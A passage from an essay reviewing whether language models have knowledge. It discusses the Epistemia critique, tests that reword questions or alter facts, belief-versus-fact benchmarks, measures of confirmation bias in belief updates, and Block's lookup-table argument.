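*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that a model's position is nothing like the assistant's. It divides human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to committing to a conclusion, and claims that humans and models differ at every stage. The assistant perceives the world, interprets situations, remembers events, wants things, reasons about causes, notices when she is unsure and has something to lose if she is wrong. According to the paper, a model has only statistical associations in place of all this.

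In their account, a language model generates text by a random walk on a graph of tokens. It draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, and nothing inside it distinguishes them. They call the result Epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel they know something without having judged it. They think more accurate answers wouldn't eliminate it, and that search tools make a system more convincing but no closer to knowing what is true.

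This is persuasive as a warning about users. However the model works, a person who gets one confident paragraph has less to compare than a person with ten search results. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning but rejects the comparison between humans and machines that it rests on. The comparison does seem forced in places. For example, it pairs human emotion and motivation with the computation in a network's layers, and human reasoning with the integration of context, although the network integrates context in those same layers.

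The claims about mechanism are weaker. Each next-token distribution depends on the whole text so far, so the network must work out the weights of the graph again at every step. The dispute is about how it does that. The evidence also counts against the claim that nothing inside a model registers truth or uncertainty. Researchers have found truth directions in several models, and TruthRL trained models to decline questions they would probably have got wrong. If a model says "I'm not sure" mainly where its answer would have been wrong, the phrase serves much of its usual purpose, even if it is only a linguistic construction, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say.

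Their account of human judgement also leaves out how much of it is second-hand. The assistant read a leaflet and remembered it, without comparing causal hypotheses about bradykinin or looking for counterexamples. Most people learn most of their medicine and history second-hand too. If she knows about the cough, the lack of a first-hand evaluation can't by itself disqualify a model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can answer that her dealings with the world, other people and institutions tend to expose her mistakes. A model whose weights stay fixed between training runs does differ from her in this respect, but the difference bears more on how long errors last than on whether a particular true answer is knowledge.

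They are right that agreement with human answers can't settle the matter, and they ask for tests of the process that produces an answer.

### Rewording the question and changing the facts

A test result separates two hypotheses only to the extent that they predict different results. Let $K$ be the hypothesis that a model knows some pharmacology and $C$ the hypothesis that it only continues familiar text. A result $r$ changes the odds between them as follows:

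$$\frac{P(K \mid r)}{P(C \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid K)}{P(r \mid C)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(C)}$$

An ordinary exam question resembles the training texts, so the probability of a right answer might be 95% under $K$ and 90% under $C$. A right answer then multiplies the odds of $K$ against $C$ by only 1.06. If the probabilities are 85% and 20% for a question with an altered fact, a right answer multiplies the odds by 4.25. If the answers are independent, one right answer to an altered question provides about as much evidence as 27 right answers to ordinary questions.

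Rewording a question tests whether a model's correct answer is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. Imagine a model that answers 90% of questions correctly in each of five wordings. If its answers depend only on whether it has the relevant fact, it will answer 90% of the questions correctly in all five wordings. If it instead has an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, that figure falls to $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. A benchmark with one wording per question can't distinguish these two cases, because the average score is 90% in both.

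Changing the facts comes closer to testing sensitivity. A researcher might describe an invented drug that works like lisinopril but doesn't affect bradykinin, and see whether the model still predicts a cough. Changing the pill's colour should not affect the prediction. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail at variations on old trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that has learned the usual answer rather than how to compare the weights might say "the same" even when the question offers two kilograms of feathers. But Millière and Buckner also warn against treating every such failure as proof of incompetence. People more readily accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason.

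Tests of false belief show the same fragility. In the children's version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child is asked where Sally will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that models respond to what a character believes, but less than people do, and that small changes to the story can break the effect. In a 2023 variant by Tomer Ullman, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe the label. That model is now very old, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which larger ones were more sensitive to what characters know.

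In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined rewording with a change of situation. They used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true although nobody can sensibly assert it. They asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether sentences like this made sense. The models mostly judged them worse than ordinary sentences and better than contradictions, as people do, and rewording didn't make the models accept them more often.

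The researchers then put the same sentence in a different scene. Robin has to read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and comment on it, and she says she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it.

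A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and a different answer when a relevant fact changes, seems to understand the case. Zheng and colleagues then tested what the models' judgements rested on. They had the models choose what to say as a speaker with given evidence and beliefs, and separately asked which speakers might have said each sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. As speakers with evidence of rain and a belief that it wasn't raining, the models would say only that it wasn't raining, but as listeners they accepted that such a person might say the paradoxical sentence. Their written reasoning tended to recall a rule, and more than 89% of the reasoning from the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences but don't apply it as a requirement on speakers.

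The mismatch isn't decisive, because a listener can allow for speakers less careful than herself. A recalled rule can also be knowledge, as it is for the pharmacy assistant. But cases where the rule doesn't apply would make a better test, because someone who has only the rule will get them wrong and someone who can work out what a speaker believes won't.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models separate what is true from what somebody believes. They put 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. These five show the range:

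| Question about a statement *p* | Right answer if *p* is true | Right answer if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that *p*? | Yes | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | Yes | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*? | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | Yes | No set answer |

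Suzgun and colleagues found that language models confirmed that a user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. The models did better with false beliefs attributed to a third person, at 80.7%. They also lacked a firm grasp of the principle that only truths can be known.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the journal version, which covers 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards were about 91% accurate at checking both true and false statements, whereas older models were 84.8% accurate on true statements and 71.5% on false ones. Other people's false beliefs lowered the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. But the newer models were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true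 one, not much better than the older models' 38.6%. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), co-author James Zou gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what fraction the user believes in, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth. Zou adds that models trained to reason had the same problem. All the named models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now have successors.

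If a user writes "I believe that *p*" and then asks "Do I believe that *p*?", a program that copied the user's words would score 100%. Language models make mistakes here, which is odd if they only continue text, and the truth of *p* seems to interfere. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this with 10 open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", it was about 14 points higher on false claims. The models were therefore less likely to confirm an attitude that conflicted with the facts, including doubt about something true.

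The models' written reasoning supports this reading. When they checked whether the claim was true, they answered questions about false beliefs correctly 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts. For expressions such as "believe" and "think", this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, while requiring a check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could mostly tell a belief from a fact, but they had been judging whether the claim was true instead of answering the question about the belief.

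A low score on this test is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the facts. A small child can know that the dog is in the garden before she can explain how knowing differs from believing. The distinction matters more if knowledge requires having reasons, because a model that can't distinguish "the user thinks so" from "it is so" can't weigh testimony.

### Revising an opinion

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme, looks at what models do with the opinions they already have. It imagines a chatbot trained on church texts in 1543. If the chatbot calls Copernicus wrong because the Pope disagrees with him, it may be perfectly honest, but it has failed to set the astronomical observations against what it had stored. The post lists seven ways to fail at truth-seeking:

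- hiding conceptual confusion under technical detail
- putting acceptability before accuracy
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- strengthening whatever the user already thinks
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- being too vague for anyone to prove wrong

Researchers can measure confirmation bias without knowing the right answers. Let $b_0$ be the probability a model gives to a claim before reasoning about it, and $b_1$ the probability afterwards. For an ideal reasoner,

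$$E[b_1 \mid b_0] = b_0$$

because anyone who expects to be more confident after thinking should be more confident already. If claims that start at 70% end up at 80% on average, and claims that start at 30% end up at 20%, the model is reasoning its way towards what it thought at first. The post, which credits this measure to He and colleagues (2025), reports that models with more predictable updates did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

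So at least some models' updates are predictable from their prior beliefs, but this measure can mislead. A model whose quick first guesses are too cautious will also move predictably away from 50%, even though this correction is justified. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its estimates.

The other measures don't reflect a single ability. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Across different system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing papers. The post also validates its consistency measure against LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers. Votes record what people prefer, so that agreement is weak evidence about truth. Some of the comparisons used models from before mid-2024, and the post describes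 its own results as preliminary.

### What each test can separate

| Test | What knowledge predicts | What mere completion predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factual questions | Mostly right answers | Right answers wherever most writers are right | The training texts contain the answers |
| Rewording | The same answer each time | Answers that vary with the phrasing | A firmly stored mistake is just as stable |
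| Changing a relevant fact | An answer that fits the new fact | The familiar answer | A memorised rule may cover the new case |
| Belief against fact | Separate answers to the two questions | Repetition of the user's claim | The model may answer the wrong question |
| Belief updates | Changes that depend on the evidence | Drift towards the first opinion | A model that never updates also passes |
| Outcomes not yet reported | Forecasts better than simple base rates | Base rates or borrowed forecasts | Leaked answers and market prices |
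| Stated confidence | More confidence where the model is right | Confidence that follows familiar phrasing | Good average calibration can hide shared errors |
| Giving reasons | A different answer when the reason fails | A fluent reason with no effect on the answer | Textbooks supply explanations too |
| Editing internal states | Related answers change together | Only similar wordings change | The edit may create an unnatural state |

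Multiplying the results, as the odds formula suggests, is valid only if the tests can go wrong for different reasons. A model trained on a benchmark and its published variants could pass several tests for that reason alone.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any test based on conversation alone. Its programmers list every sensible exchange up to some length, and the machine finds the user's words in the list and returns the next line. It would name lisinopril's side effect under every wording and change its answer whenever the user changed a fact. Because the machine only matches strings, Block concluded that good conversation doesn't prove intelligence. The same argument applies to knowledge, since the machine's answers would be as reliable as its programmers, but only the programmers would have found out what is true.

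No real model can work by storing every possible conversation. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow each word, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about $10^{12}$ bits. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that isn't in their training data.

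Block's machine is a proof about what is possible, so its size doesn't refute him. But its size does mean that sceptics need a smaller alternative to knowledge, such as a large number of narrow rules that each work near familiar cases. A network could fit these into a trillion bits. Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is partly a "bag of heuristics" of this sort. Teachers rarely worry about this with students, who can't absorb a whole library of past questions, so a test that is good evidence about a student may be much weaker evidence about a model.

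Editing a network's internal states helps because a list of stored replies and a shared representation respond differently to edits. In Block's machine, editing the reply to "Does lisinopril cause a cough?" doesn't change the reply to "Why do my new tablets make my throat tickle?" If a network answers both questions from one internal state, editing that state should change both answers and leave unrelated ones alone. Such an edit can show that the answers agree because of something they share, which can't be seen from behaviour alone. This is why the edits to Othello-GPT were persuasive.

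Examining a model's internals can also show that it has an ability its wrong answers seemed to rule out. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, which works whatever the subject, and that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it and lead to wrong answers.

In a proposal that Millière and Buckner describe, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as a belief only if it is accurate, is consistent with the model's other states, can be read by the same method on different subjects and guides what the model says. They think current methods fall short. Nguyen and Salim had difficulty showing that a state meets the last requirement when they weakened the models' attention to the user's claim during the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while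 accuracy at checking the same claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects. Their explanation fits the behaviour of all ten models, but this intervention clearly supports it in only one.

Editing a model's internal state can show that the state influences an answer, but not whether it tracks the truth or common opinion. The work on truth directions also leaves this open. To distinguish the two, researchers could train a small model on leaflets that all list a certain side effect of a drug and on trial reports whose figures rule it out. They could then find the state that controls the model's answers about the drug and check whether it follows the leaflets or the trials.
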